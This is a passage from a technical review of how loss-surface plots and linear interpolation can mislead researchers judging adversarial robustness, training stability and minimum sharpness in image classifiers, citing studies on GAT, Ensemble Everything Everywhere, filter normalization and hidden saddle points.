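GAT has held up at the perturbation size used in 2020. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented 21 training methods in a single codebase, with the same network and training schedule for each. On CIFAR-10, GAT kept 49.2 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack and ranked eighth. This is slightly better than its original result, though the benchmark adds two general improvements to every method. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, Mehouachi and Jabari (2025) tested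 their own method under the same protocol and give the perturbation limit as 8/255. GAT did worse on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, where it kept 11.3 per cent accuracy and ranked 18th of 20.

GAT failed against larger perturbations. In *Make Some Noise*, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) trained networks with GAT separately for each perturbation size, then tested them with a multi-step attack of that size. Accuracy under attack was 51.0 per cent at 8/255 and 43.3 per cent at 10/255, but only 14.9 per cent at 12/255, where runs differed widely, and 1.3 per cent at 16/255. Between 10/255 and 16/255, accuracy on ordinary images rose from 73.7 to 82.2 per cent, so anyone watching only that number would have thought the networks were improving. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (2023) also reports that GAT collapses under larger attacks.

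Sriramanan and colleagues wrote that models trained with GAT don't suffer from catastrophic overfitting. Their evidence included six training runs with very similar results and a close match between the losses under single-step and multi-step attacks. The later results contradict this general claim, but not the surface plot, which depicted one network trained for smaller perturbations.

Even at a fixed perturbation size, one good network may not show whether a training method is reliable. Mehouachi and Jabari trained three networks with the same single-step method at 8/255, changing only the random seed. Two runs reached about 49 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack. In the third, accuracy on validation images under a multi-step attack fell from 47 to 16 per cent at the 37th pass through the data. A plot from either good run could not have shown this risk.

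### A spiky surface and an inflated score

In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere. It makes noisy copies of the input image at several resolutions, feeds them through the network together, and combines predictions from several of its layers. The defence seemed promising, partly because perturbations aimed at a class, such as "cat", looked like that class, as they often do for adversarially robust networks.

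Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) began their re-evaluation in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* with a surface plot. One axis pointed towards a known adversarial example and the other in a random perpendicular direction. The surface was extremely spiky, with many local minima where a gradient-based search could get stuck. They concluded that simple gradient-based attacks on the full defence were unlikely to find adversarial examples, however many existed.

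In a second check, Zhang and colleagues retrained the last layer of the network so that every input was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original evaluation's attack. The attack found one only 60 per cent of the time. Because it often misses adversarial examples known to exist, its results cannot support a claim that the network has few of them.

They then built attacks that took account of the defence's randomness and of its unusual way of combining predictions. The limit was 8/255 throughout.

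| Accuracy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| Under attack, as claimed in the defence's paper | 72% | 48% |
| Original test, rerun with the public code | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Attacks adapted to the defence | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The paper's higher figures come from larger models, longer training and added adversarial training, and neither those models nor their training code is public. The fair comparison for CIFAR-10 is therefore between 61.8 and 10.9 per cent. The new figures come from only 100 test images, but a drop of 51 points is far too large to be sampling error.

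In an earlier version of the re-evaluation, Fort found a bug that allowed perturbations ten times larger than the limit. The corrected attack saves its adversarial examples to disk, and a separate program checks their size and runs the original defence on them. Anyone can check a claimed failure of the defence this way, which is a large part of why evidence against a defence is easier to trust than evidence for it.

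### Discrediting a test and certifying a defence

Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack is enough to defeat a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. The same asymmetry applies to surface plots. A rough surface gives a reason why a gradient-based attack may have failed, which undermines any accuracy figure that depends on that attack. A smooth surface rules out this reason only in the plotted plane. There may still be errors within the permitted distance that the attack missed.

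A rough loss surface is more a reason to doubt the test than to doubt the defence. *Keep It Real* (2025) studies defences that compress and reconstruct an image to remove perturbations. One had a spiky loss surface, which the paper takes as a sign of some gradient masking. A version with more realistic reconstructions had a similar surface but was more robust, and the paper attributes the gain to realism, not to extra masking. For another defence, the paper replaced the gradient in the attack with random noise. The attack did about as well as before, which is strong evidence that the gradient had been useless. This comparison tests the gradient directly, without requiring anyone to judge by eye how smooth a surface is.

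The way a loss surface is plotted can also make it look smooth. When Zhang and colleagues held the randomness of Ensemble Everything Everywhere fixed, its spiky surface became much smoother. Averaging over many random draws partly smoothed it. The network's weights were the same in all three plots, and its accuracy under the adapted attacks was still about 11 per cent. Fixing or averaging the randomness is reasonable, because an attacker can do the same, but the resulting smoothness is not a sign of robustness.

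*DRIFT* (2025), which describes a defence based on random filters, plots the average loss over 128 draws, using the same random filters at every point. The surface is smooth and nearly flat, and the paper takes this as a sign that the defence doesn't rely on obfuscated gradients, though it qualifies the claim with "per this diagnostic". Both axes are random, so the plane almost entirely misses any particular harmful direction, as the random slices in the previous section did.

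The plot also covers a very small region. According to the paper, the axes have length 1 and the plot extends 3/255 along each. An attack that changes every colour value by 3/255 moves even a 32 by 32 image 55 times that distance. Almost any differentiable network would look smooth over such a short distance. The loss varies by only about 0.00005 across the whole square, and a gradient that had almost vanished would produce the same near-flatness.

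Vanished gradients occur in practice. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) examines classifiers for marks on ballots, some of which had gradients of exactly zero during attacks. The networks were so confident that their output probabilities were often exactly 1 and 0, and the paper attributes the zero gradients to the limited precision of computer arithmetic. If the probability of the correct label rounds to 1, the standard loss is exactly zero, and it stays zero at every nearby point where the same rounding occurs. A surface plot there would be perfectly flat, which would look like the ideal result of the smoothness check, but a standard gradient-based attack would have no gradient to follow. A modified loss restored usable gradients.

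Choosing the axes by a search makes a plot more informative. Mehouachi and Jabari plot the loss around an image along the two directions in which it curves most strongly upwards and most strongly downwards, or least upwards if it curves up everywhere. They find these directions from the Hessian of the loss with respect to the image's colour values. At the image itself, the curvature in every other direction lies between these two extremes, so the plot bounds the curvature across all 3,072 dimensions. This bound holds only at that point, and low curvature does not rule out nearby errors, because the loss can rise in a straight line to a nearby decision boundary.

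Recent evaluations rely mainly on attacks. Pan and Yao measure accuracy under several attacks, averaged over three training runs, and warn that using the usual multi-step attack alone may overestimate robustness. Zhang and colleagues argue that even AutoAttack isn't enough for an unusual defence. On CIFAR-10, Ensemble Everything Everywhere was more than five times as accurate under AutoAttack as under attacks adapted to it. They ask authors to try as hard as they can to break their own defence before claiming it is robust. Even then, the measured accuracy is only an upper limit on robustness, because a better attack could lower it. A lower limit requires a different method, such as certification, which computes a bound on how far an image can change before its label could change.

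## Loss plotted along a straight line from start to finish of training

Slices work in the space of weights as well as in the space of inputs, and the simplest slice is a line. Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, drew the line between two points that every training run supplies: the random weights at the start, $\theta_i$, and the trained weights at the end, $\theta_f$. They computed the loss over the whole training set at

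$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_i + \alpha\,\theta_f$$

for values of α from 0 to 1. At α = 0.5, every weight is halfway between its initial and final values. This method, linear interpolation, needs no gradients and only a few dozen evaluations of the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues wanted to know whether training has to get past obstacles such as local minima, which are points lower than everything nearby but higher than the best solution.

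### A smooth descent in early networks

Goodfellow and colleagues plotted the loss along this line for seven models, including several image classifiers and a language model. In most of them the loss fell steadily, roughly like one side of a bowl. For one classifier of handwritten digits, they checked for small bumps by sampling 200 points and zooming in on the first and last hundredth of the line, and found none. They concluded that training works on so many tasks because "these tasks are relatively easy to optimize".

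They qualified this conclusion by noting that all seven models were known to perform well, possibly because earlier researchers had tuned the settings until the problem became easy. Loss also rose partway along two of the lines. The line for a CIFAR-10 image classifier had a low barrier near the start, and the line for a generative model of digits had a separate local minimum with high error, which training had passed at some distance.

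Researchers now use the term monotonic linear interpolation when the loss never rises along the line from start to finish. According to *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024), they have used this property as a rough measure of how well-behaved a loss landscape is, because convex (bowl-shaped) problems also have it. But as with any slice, the loss can have this property along one line even if the whole landscape isn't convex.

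There is also a problem with the direction of the line, which nobody knows until training has finished. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation*, show how much this matters with the function

$$f(x, z) = -T(x,x,x) + \|x\|^4 + z^4$$

Here x is a list of numbers, z is a single number, and T(x,x,x) is a weighted sum of products of three entries of x, with fixed coefficients. Minimizing f is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Yet if the coefficients have a standard overall size and the line starts at x = 0 with z above about 1.06, the loss falls along a smooth convex curve all the way to the minimum. The hard part is finding the right direction for x, which the line already has because it ends at the minimum.

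Their second example is easy to minimize, but the loss has a bump along the straight line from start to finish. Its landscape is a circular trough, slightly deeper on one side, around a central hump. From almost any starting point, following the slope downhill leads into the trough and round to its lowest point. The straight line cuts across the side of the hump. From one point in the trough, the loss along the line rises from −0.83 to −0.51 at the halfway mark, then falls to −1.33.

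### Plateaus and barriers in larger networks

Frankle (2020), in *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, repeated the experiment with a small network for handwritten digits, two larger ones for CIFAR-10 (VGG-16 and ResNet-20), and ResNet-50 for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. He measured the loss on test images at 100 points along each line, in three runs per network. The results for the small network matched those of Goodfellow and colleagues. For the two CIFAR-10 networks, the loss stayed close to its initial value along most of the line, and the error stayed at chance level until near the end. For ResNet-50, Frankle saw no improvement before the last point, and the network still performed at chance level when its weights were about 99 per cent of the way to their final values.

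The loss hardly rose on any of these lines, so a test that only checks for monotonicity would treat them much like the smooth descent on handwritten digits. But the slope on the digits would guide a search along the line from the start, which a plateau can't do because the loss barely changes there.

Frankle then moved the start of the line to later points in training. A barrier appeared once the line began at about step 16 of 62,560 for the CIFAR-10 networks and about step 256 of 112,590 for ResNet-50. It disappeared when the line began after about 2,000 steps for ResNet-20 and 50,000 for ResNet-50. Because a few steps of training were enough to produce a barrier, its absence on the first line does not show that training never meets obstacles. Frankle suggests that either poor choices are made early in training, or the untrained network is so bad that the line from it is trivial.

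In *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, Lucas, Bae and colleagues (2021) looked for training choices that make the loss rise somewhere along the line. They compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small batch of examples, with Adam, which also adapts the step size for each weight. They varied the learning rate, which scales the steps, and trained networks with and without batch normalization, which rescales signals inside the network using averages over a batch. The table gives the share of lines along which the loss rose at some point, for digit and clothing classifiers that reached a low training loss.

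| Learning rate | SGD with batch normalization | SGD without | Adam with batch normalization | Adam without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 83% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 20% | 100% | No network reached the loss |
| 1.0 | 83% | 0% | 100% | No network reached the loss |

Some of these cells contain only four networks, but the effect of combining Adam with batch normalization is clear. The initial weights also matter. For residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 with SGD and batch normalization, the loss rose somewhere along 54 per cent of the lines. That share fell to zero when Lucas and colleagues set the initial weights so that each block of layers passed its input on almost unchanged.

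Whether the loss falls steadily along the line depends largely on how far the weights travel. On handwritten digits, SGD at learning rates up to 0.03 left the weights between 8 and 14 units from where they started, while Adam at its lowest learning rate left them about 350 units away. To separate the effect of step length from that of direction, Lucas and colleagues combined each optimizer's directions with the other's step lengths. The loss fell all the way along every line with Adam's directions and SGD's step lengths, but rose somewhere on every line with SGD's directions and Adam's step lengths.

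They also proved a sufficient condition for the squared error never to rise along the line. As the weights move along it, the network's output traces a curve that ends at the correct answer. If this curve turns through less than a right angle in total, the error cannot rise. The condition depends only on how much the output curve bends between two fixed settings of the weights, so it doesn't reflect how hard the second setting was to find.

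### The shape of the line and the success of training

Lucas and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the task by replacing some of the labels in a set of clothing images with random ones, from none to all in steps of 2.5 percentage points. When every label is random, a network can only memorize them. The loss fell monotonically along the line at every level of randomness. In other experiments with small training sets, the loss jumped about during training but was still smooth along the line.

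A bump in the loss along the line is a poor warning sign that a network will do badly on new images. Networks with a bump averaged 96.94 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 97.14 per cent for those without. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 75.83 and 76.99 per cent. These averages mix networks with different settings, so we can't conclude that the bump caused the small differences.

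Vlaar and Frankle (2022) tested this more systematically in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?* They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10, usually ten times per condition. They varied the initial weights, the data, the optimizer and the architecture, and checked whether changes in the shape of the loss curve along the line accompanied changes in test accuracy. The shape did not reliably indicate accuracy. Vlaar and Frankle therefore doubt that the presence or absence of a barrier along the line is necessarily connected to the success of training. Most of their evidence comes from one kind of network on one dataset, but it is enough to undermine a general rule for inferring accuracy from the curve's shape.

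### Why the error stays at chance level

Wang and colleagues offer an explanation of the plateau that doesn't involve obstacles. Each layer of a network multiplies its input by weights and then usually adds a bias, a trained constant that is the same for every input. Suppose the initial weights are small enough to ignore and the biases start at zero. A fraction α of the way along the line, every weight and bias is then about α times its final value. The signal from the image passes through all r layers, so its strength is about $\alpha^r$ times its strength at the end of training, while the last layer's biases are scaled only by α.

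Halfway along the line in a ten-layer network, the signal has about a thousandth of its final strength, while the last biases have half of theirs. The network therefore assigns every image to the class with the largest bias. With ten equally common classes, it is wrong 90 per cent of the time, exactly as often as if it were guessing. If S is the final strength of the signal and Δ the final gap between the biases, the signal overtakes the gap at roughly

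$$\alpha = \left(\frac{\Delta}{S}\right)^{1/(r-1)}$$

When the gap is one-tenth as large as the signal, this happens 32 per cent of the way along the line with three layers and 77 per cent of the way with ten.

Wang and colleagues analysed a simplified network and found that the biases differ, even when every class has the same number of examples, because the network learns some classes before others. Once the network has learned a class, it recognizes that class's own images but still gives the class some probability on images from classes it hasn't learned yet. The total probability given to the learned class is then too high, so training lowers its bias. The class learned last ends up with the largest bias. The biases followed this order in small experiments with two and three digits, though Wang and colleagues sometimes saw exceptions elsewhere.

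They tested the explanation on a ten-layer network for handwritten digits and on VGG-16 for CIFAR-100. Networks without biases had a much shorter error plateau or none. In a second experiment, they kept the trained biases and the same weights at both endpoints, but changed the route between them so that the biases grew as slowly as the signal. This also shortened the error plateau considerably.

Neither change had much effect on the plateau in the loss. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss plateau to the weak signal itself. They found that it lasted longer in deeper networks and in networks with smaller initial weights, although training succeeded in all their settings. Their theorem assumes small initial weights, and their version of VGG-16 had no batch normalization, so the explanation may be incomplete for the residual networks in Frankle's experiments.

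### Networks that training never visited

Like any slice, the line shows real loss values, so a bump on it is a real feature of the landscape. But training takes a different path between the two ends, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out in an appendix. For one digit classifier, they added a second axis for the distance between the line and the training path. The plot showed a low but very steep wall that confined training to a narrow canyon away from the line.

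The shape of the loss along the line doesn't depend much on where a particular run began. Lucas and colleagues drew lines to a trained network from 15 random starting points not used in its training. Whether the loss fell steadily or had a bump along the line from the original start, it did the same along the other lines. An overseer who wants to know whether a run was stable would learn more from a record of the loss during training.

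Researchers still draw conclusions about the loss landscape from such lines. *Seq-to-Final* (2024), a benchmark for models whose data change over time, found lines along which the loss was almost flat except for sharp changes near both ends. The paper suggests that the landscape of residual networks may be highly non-convex near the two endpoints, with a fairly wide plateau between them. That is possible, but a flat stretch along one line doesn't show how wide the plateau is in other directions.

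Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard (2026), in *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks*, applied the test to networks trained to satisfy an equation from physics. They ran each combination of two versions of the loss and three scales of initial weights ten times, and the loss fell monotonically along the line in all 60 runs. They also used other methods to study the landscapes, which they say "appear smooth, well-conditioned, and convex in the vicinity of the solution".

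Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard also drew straight lines between pairs of trained networks that had started from different random weights. Each line crossed a high loss barrier, but a curve they found by optimization between the same two networks had none. This can happen even in a model with only two weights. Goodfellow and colleagues use the loss $(1 - w_1 w_2)^2$, which is zero wherever the two weights multiply to 1. The loss climbs to 0.32 at the midpoint of the straight line between the solutions (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2), but it stays at zero along the curve $w_2 = 1/w_1$, which joins the same two points.

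## Two-dimensional loss plots: weight scale and hidden saddle points

The most common loss plot needs only one network and no second endpoint. It starts from the trained weights, θ*, and adds two random directions, δ and η, each a list of random numbers as long as the list of weights. Li and colleagues write the plotted surface as

$$f(\alpha,\beta) = L(\theta^* + \alpha\delta + \beta\eta)$$

A two-dimensional loss plot is made the same way as a slice through input space, except that its centre is the trained network instead of a photograph. Every other point is the same network with all its weights changed.

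Readers of a two-dimensional loss plot usually want to know whether training ended at a minimum, and whether that minimum is flat or sharp. Many researchers believe that networks at flat minima make fewer errors on new data, though others dispute this. *Decoupled Generative Modeling for Human-Object Interaction Synthesis* (2025), a paper on generating the movements of people handling objects, presents such a plot as an indication of whether the solution lies in a smooth basin or among sharper, narrower valleys. These plots can mislead readers on both questions, because the apparent sharpness depends on the scale of the weights, which can be arbitrary, and a random plane can make a saddle point look like a minimum.

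### One network at two scales

Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, so multiplying a unit's input by 10 also multiplies its output by 10. Multiplying all the weights in one layer by 10 and dividing those in the next layer by 10 therefore leaves the network's output unchanged for every input.

The smallest example has two layers with one weight each, $w_1$ and $w_2$. For an input of 1 and a correct answer of 1, the squared error is $(1 - w_1 w_2)^2$, the loss that Goodfellow and colleagues used for their two-weight model. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) define the same function and both give zero loss, but the loss around them looks very different.

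| | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss after adding 0.1 to $w_1$ | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Loss after adding 0.1 to $w_2$ | 0.01 | 1 |
| Largest curvature | 4 | 200 |

An overseer who compared plots of the two networks would call the second fifty times sharper. Batch normalization makes the problem worse because it rescales the preceding layer's output, so the size of that layer's weights doesn't affect the network's output.

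Li and colleagues showed the same effect in a real classifier. They trained a nine-layer VGG network on CIFAR-10 twice, computing each update from 128 images in one run and from 8,192 in the other, and plotted the loss along the line between the two solutions. The small-batch solution looked wide and the large-batch solution looked sharp. The small-batch network also had the lower test error, which matched the common belief that flatter minima generalize better. When they repeated the experiment with weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights during training, the small-batch solution looked sharp and the large-batch solution looked wide, but the small-batch network still had the lower test error.

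The reversal came from the size of the weights. In each experiment, the solution with the smaller weights looked sharper, because a step of fixed length is a larger relative change to small weights. Weight decay shrinks the weights a little at every update, and small batches mean many more updates in each pass through the data, so small-batch training with weight decay led to smaller weights.

### Filter normalization

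Li and colleagues proposed to measure each step relative to the weights it changes. A filter is the group of weights that produces one output of a layer. Let $\theta_{i,j}$ be filter j of layer i, and $d_{i,j}$ the corresponding part of a random direction. Filter normalization replaces

$$d_{i,j} \leftarrow \frac{d_{i,j}}{\|d_{i,j}\|}\,\|\theta_{i,j}\|$$

so that every part of the direction has the same length as the filter it will be added to.

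In the two-weight example, each filter is a single weight, so a step of α along a normalized direction changes each weight by α times its own size. If both weights grow, the product $w_1 w_2$ becomes $(1+\alpha)^2$, whether the weights started at (1, 1) or at (10, 0.1). The two plots are now identical, as they should be, because both pairs of starting weights compute the same function.

Normalizing filters made the differences in sharpness between the VGG networks much smaller, and the remaining differences agreed with the test errors. Large batches gave slightly sharper minima and higher test error. Normalizing whole layers instead of filters worked less well, because one network then looked flatter than another despite having a higher test error.

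Li and colleagues also plotted residual networks with and without skip connections, the links that carry a layer's input past it unchanged. The loss surface of the networks without skip connections was nearly convex at 20 layers but chaotic at 56 and 110. Adding skip connections kept the central basin almost the same width and shape at 20 and 110 layers. Networks with more filters per layer also had wider, smoother basins, and across these plots the flatter-looking networks had lower test errors. This is useful evidence, but they judged flatness by eye. They also compared architectures that differ in many ways besides flatness, so the plots don't show that flatness caused the lower errors.

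The chaotic surfaces are particularly open to question. Li, Li and Zhan (2024), in *Visualizing, Rethinking, and Mining the Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks*, examined the published code and retrained the networks without skip connections. Their 110-layer version reached only 10.09 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10 per cent, so its plot shows the loss around a network that had learned almost nothing. The 56-layer version reached 87 per cent, but the chaos around it was almost entirely in regions where the loss was worse than random guessing. Such networks' losses could reach 100,000, and the original plots used a logarithmic scale to make the differences visible.

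The surface around the 56-layer network also looked smooth when Li, Li and Zhan zoomed out and kept the same number of grid points. With wider gaps between points, the plot can miss the fluctuations. An overseer therefore needs to know the plot's extent, number of grid points and vertical scale before drawing conclusions from how rough a surface looks.

Filter normalization makes plots of different networks more comparable, but it only sets the length of each filter's part of a plotted direction. Each part still points in a random direction, so the plot misses most of how the loss changes along any particular direction in weight space.

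### Why the average random plot is never a saddle

How does the curvature of the plot relate to that of the full loss? Böttcher and Wheeler (2022), in *Visualizing High-Dimensional Loss Landscapes with Hessian Directions*, worked this out for points where all the slopes are zero. Let $\kappa_1, \dots, \kappa_N$ be the eigenvalues of the Hessian H, one for each principal direction. Close to such a point, the loss along a direction δ is

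$$L(\theta^* + \alpha\delta) \approx L(\theta^*) + \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\kappa_i z_i^2$$

where $z_i$ is the component of δ along the i-th principal direction. The sum is the curvature of the plot along that axis.

Suppose the entries of δ are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. This distribution looks the same from every angle, so each $z_i$ follows it too, and $z_i^2$ is 1 on average. The expected curvature along δ is therefore

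$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\kappa_i = \mathrm{tr}(H)$$

The trace, tr(H), is the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries, which always equals the sum of its eigenvalues. The same argument applies to the other axis, η. The plot's Hessian also has a mixed entry, $\sum \kappa_i z_i y_i$, where $y_i$ are the components of η. It averages to zero, because each product is as likely to be positive as negative. The expected Hessian of the plot is then

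$$\begin{pmatrix} \mathrm{tr}(H) & 0 \\ 0 & \mathrm{tr}(H) \end{pmatrix}$$

The average plot has the same curvature in both directions, so it can't be a saddle, which needs one positive and one negative curvature. It is a bowl if the trace is positive, a dome if the trace is negative, and flat if the trace is zero. For directions of length 1, the expected curvature is the trace divided by N, which is the mean curvature of the full surface.

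Filter normalization doesn't change this pattern. It gives some filters' curvatures more weight in the sum, but the two axes still have the same expected curvature as each other, and the mixed entry still averages to zero.

The curvature in individual plots varies around the average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2\sum\kappa_i^2}$ along each axis for unnormalized directions. At a point with 990 principal curvatures of +1 and ten of −1, the mean is the trace, 980, and the standard deviation is about 45. A random axis that curves downwards would be more than 21 standard deviations below the mean, so in practice no random plot would show the ten downward directions.

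Böttcher and Wheeler dispute Li and colleagues' statement that the plot's principal curvatures are weighted averages of those of the full surface. They argue that the averages are over entries of the Hessian instead. The distinction matters little for reading a plot. Any line in the plane is also a direction in weight space, so its curvature is a sum of the full surface's principal curvatures with nonnegative coefficients. Li and colleagues had already warned that a convex-looking plot only means that the positive curvatures dominate.

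### A saddle with 800 ways down

Böttcher and Wheeler built a saddle to test how often random planes reveal one. Their loss function has 2n + 1 weights. With w for the last weight, a for the list of the first ñ weights and b for the list of the 2n − ñ weights in between, it is

$$L = \frac{w}{2}\left(\|a\|^2 - \|b\|^2\right)$$

They examined the point where w is 1 and all the other weights are 0. With n = 900 and ñ = 1,000, the loss there has curvature +1 in 1,000 directions, −1 in 800 and 0 in the one remaining direction, so the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of these curvatures, is 200.

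Random planes rarely reveal the 800 directions that curve downward. Böttcher and Wheeler drew 10,000 pairs of random directions, and the two principal curvatures had opposite signs for only about 0.5 per cent of the pairs. The curvature along one axis has a standard deviation of 60, so zero lies more than three standard deviations below the mean. Treating the entries of the plot's Hessian as normally distributed gives a similar figure of about 0.3 per cent. The caption of their figure puts the excess of upward directions at 100, but the formula gives 200. With an excess of 100, about one plane in five would show a saddle, which the simulation rules out.

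A slice along two principal directions looks different, and its shape depends on which two are chosen. At the same point, the plot is a saddle if the loss curves upward along one axis and downward along the other, a dome if it curves downward along both, and a bowl if it curves upward along both.

Random planes reveal a saddle more often when upward and downward directions balance. In another example with equal numbers of each, Böttcher and Wheeler estimate that about three-quarters of random planes show a saddle. But averaging the Hessians of many such plots gives a surface with no curvature. They conclude that flatness in random plots is a poor measure of how well a network will generalize, because it may come from large curvatures that cancel out. This is a serious objection to treating a flat plot as evidence of a flat minimum, although it doesn't explain why filter-normalized plots matched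 test error in the networks that Li and colleagues trained.

### Two trained image classifiers

In a revised version of their paper, Böttcher and Wheeler say that a point with zero slope in a high-dimensional loss landscape is almost certainly a saddle, not a minimum. If so, a bowl shape plotted in a random plane should often be misleading. They tested this on two networks trained on CIFAR-10 with stochastic gradient descent.

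Plotting a saddle first required finding the downward direction. A program can multiply the Hessian by a vector v by computing the gradient, taking its dot product with v, and differentiating the result, without writing out the whole matrix. An iterative algorithm uses these products to find the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, which was 1,937.5 for DenseNet-121. Subtracting 1,937.5 from every eigenvalue turns the most negative one, −109.1, into −2,046.6. That now has the largest absolute value, so a second run of the algorithm finds the downward direction.

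| | ResNet-56 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 855,770 | 6,956,298 |
| Largest upward curvature | 5,007.9 | 1,937.5 |
| Largest downward curvature | −16.4 | −109.1 |
| Shape in a random plane | Bowl | Bowl |
| Shape along the two extreme directions | Saddle | Saddle |

Böttcher and Wheeler applied filter normalization to the random directions for ResNet-56, but this did not reveal the saddle point. In that network, the steepest upward curvature is about 300 times as large as the steepest downward one, and the drop in loss is easiest to see by zooming in on the centre of the plot. In DenseNet-121, moving 0.2 units along the downward direction reduced the training loss to less than a tenth of its value at the centre. When any given direction is projected onto a random plane through this network's weight space, typically only about 0.0005 of its length remains, and the lowest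 point in the random plot was very close to the centre.

An overseer relying on the random plots would thus have misjudged whether training had reached a minimum, though it is less clear that the mistake would have mattered.

### Whether the hidden directions matter

The strongest evidence that missed saddle points may not matter comes from the same DenseNet. At the point with the lowest training loss, the loss on test images was high. Following the downward direction would have made the network fit the training data better but perform worse on new images. Böttcher and Wheeler suggest that downward directions may be more useful in problems where a main goal is to approximate an unknown function as closely as possible and the difference between training and test error doesn't matter. For an overseer of an image classifier, a missed saddle of this kind is probably not a safety concern in itself.

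Li and colleagues had also looked for hidden downward curvature. At each point of their plots, they computed the most negative and most positive eigenvalues of the full Hessian and mapped the ratio of their sizes. Over a large part of the plot for a DenseNet, the negative eigenvalue was less than 1 per cent as large as the positive one. The ratio was much larger in the chaotic plots. This check uses information from all the dimensions, and it would have exposed the toy saddle, where the ratio is 100 per cent. For Böttcher and Wheeler's networks, the ratio is 0.3 per cent for ResNet-56 and 5.6 per cent for DenseNet-121, so plots that look equally convex can hide different amounts of downward curvature.

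Downward curvature also tends to shrink during training. Li, Li and Zhan plotted the loss along the most negative eigenvectors after 10, 50 and 200 passes through the data. In two simpler networks, the loss at first fell on both sides of the centre, but the drop became smaller as the networks converged. After 200 passes, they had difficulty finding a direction in which the loss fell both ways, even when they trained the direction to minimise the average loss along it. Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard saw a similar trend in their physics networks, where the most negative eigenvalue started with a magnitude between 10 and 100 and ended close to zero.

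But a random plot looks much the same before training has finished. Li, Li and Zhan found a basin in random directions even around a residual network trained for only 10 passes, when its loss could still fall a long way. All 100 random directions they tested were within about 0.25 degrees of perpendicular to the direction of steepest descent. Even with a step ten times as long, the best of the 100 lowered the loss negligibly.

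*Large Scale Structure of Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (Fort and Jastrzebski, 2019) explains the effect with a simple model. It treats the good solutions as a large, nearly flat region and the loss as the distance to that region. Suppose the weight space has 10,000 dimensions, and the region extends along 9,000 of them. A network at distance 1 from the region takes a random step of length 10. About a tenth of the step's squared length falls in the other 1,000 dimensions, nearly perpendicular to the direction back to the region, so the new distance is about √(1 + 10), or 3.3. Almost every random direction gives about the same increase. The network therefore seems to lie at the bottom of a round well, although a step of length 1 in the right direction would bring the loss to zero.

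Random planes can hide flat directions as well as downward ones. Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard's plots showed smooth, round bowls around the trained networks, yet nearly all the Hessian's eigenvalues were close to zero and only a few were large. Every random axis has a component along each steep direction. With two or more steep directions, the loss therefore curves upwards in every direction on almost every random plane through a flat-bottomed valley, and the valley's flat directions don't appear in the plot.

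To explore what the planes left out, Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard repeatedly moved the weights along the direction of least curvature, recalculating that direction after each step. After 500 steps, the weights were a distance of about 20 from the solution, whose weight vector had a length of about 8, and the loss had changed by less than a billionth. In a plot of the loss on a random plane, the same solution looks like an isolated minimum.

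### What random plots can measure

Since the expected curvature along a random line equals the trace of the Hessian, one can estimate the trace by fitting parabolas to the loss along many random lines and averaging their curvatures. Böttcher and Wheeler tried this on their artificial losses, using short lines around the centre. The estimates converged about as quickly as those of Hutchinson's standard method, which needs products of the Hessian with random vectors, while the new method needs only values of the loss. A large set of random lines therefore gives a legitimate estimate of mean curvature, though a single random plot contains just two independent directions.

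Mean curvature may be related to how well a network performs. In *Landscaper*, a paper on a software package for analysing loss landscapes, Chen, Hadler and colleagues (2026) compared SchNet and DimeNet++, two networks that predict properties of molecules. Across ten properties, they found a correlation of −0.77 between the difference in trace and the gap in performance, and concluded that a smaller trace goes with higher accuracy.

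The results in the paper's own table suggest the opposite. DimeNet++ was less accurate than SchNet on only two of the ten properties, and those were the two where its trace was furthest below SchNet's. The correlation between the fall in the trace and the fall in the error from SchNet to DimeNet++, calculated from the table, is −0.77, so larger falls in the trace tended to accompany smaller falls in the error. Ten of the 20 traces are negative, so if those values are accurate, random slices through half of these trained networks would on average curve downwards at the centre rather than forming the usual bowl.

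The loss surface can also become sharper at the centre while the wider surface becomes smoother. Chen and colleagues scored the wider surface by combining the depth and size of the basins in a sampled region, with lower scores for smoother landscapes. They applied this score to language models saved at five stages of training. Between steps 20,000 and 40,000 of one run, the plotted surface became smoother and the score fell, but the trace rose. Someone who saw only the trace might have concluded that the landscape was becoming sharper.

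The new score also has limits. Although it was about 40 times lower for a 20-layer residual network with skip connections than for one without, in line with the earlier plots, the score for networks without skip connections varied so much between random seeds that its standard deviation exceeded its mean. For the molecule networks, the score did not correlate significantly with the difference in performance.

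### Plots along Hessian directions

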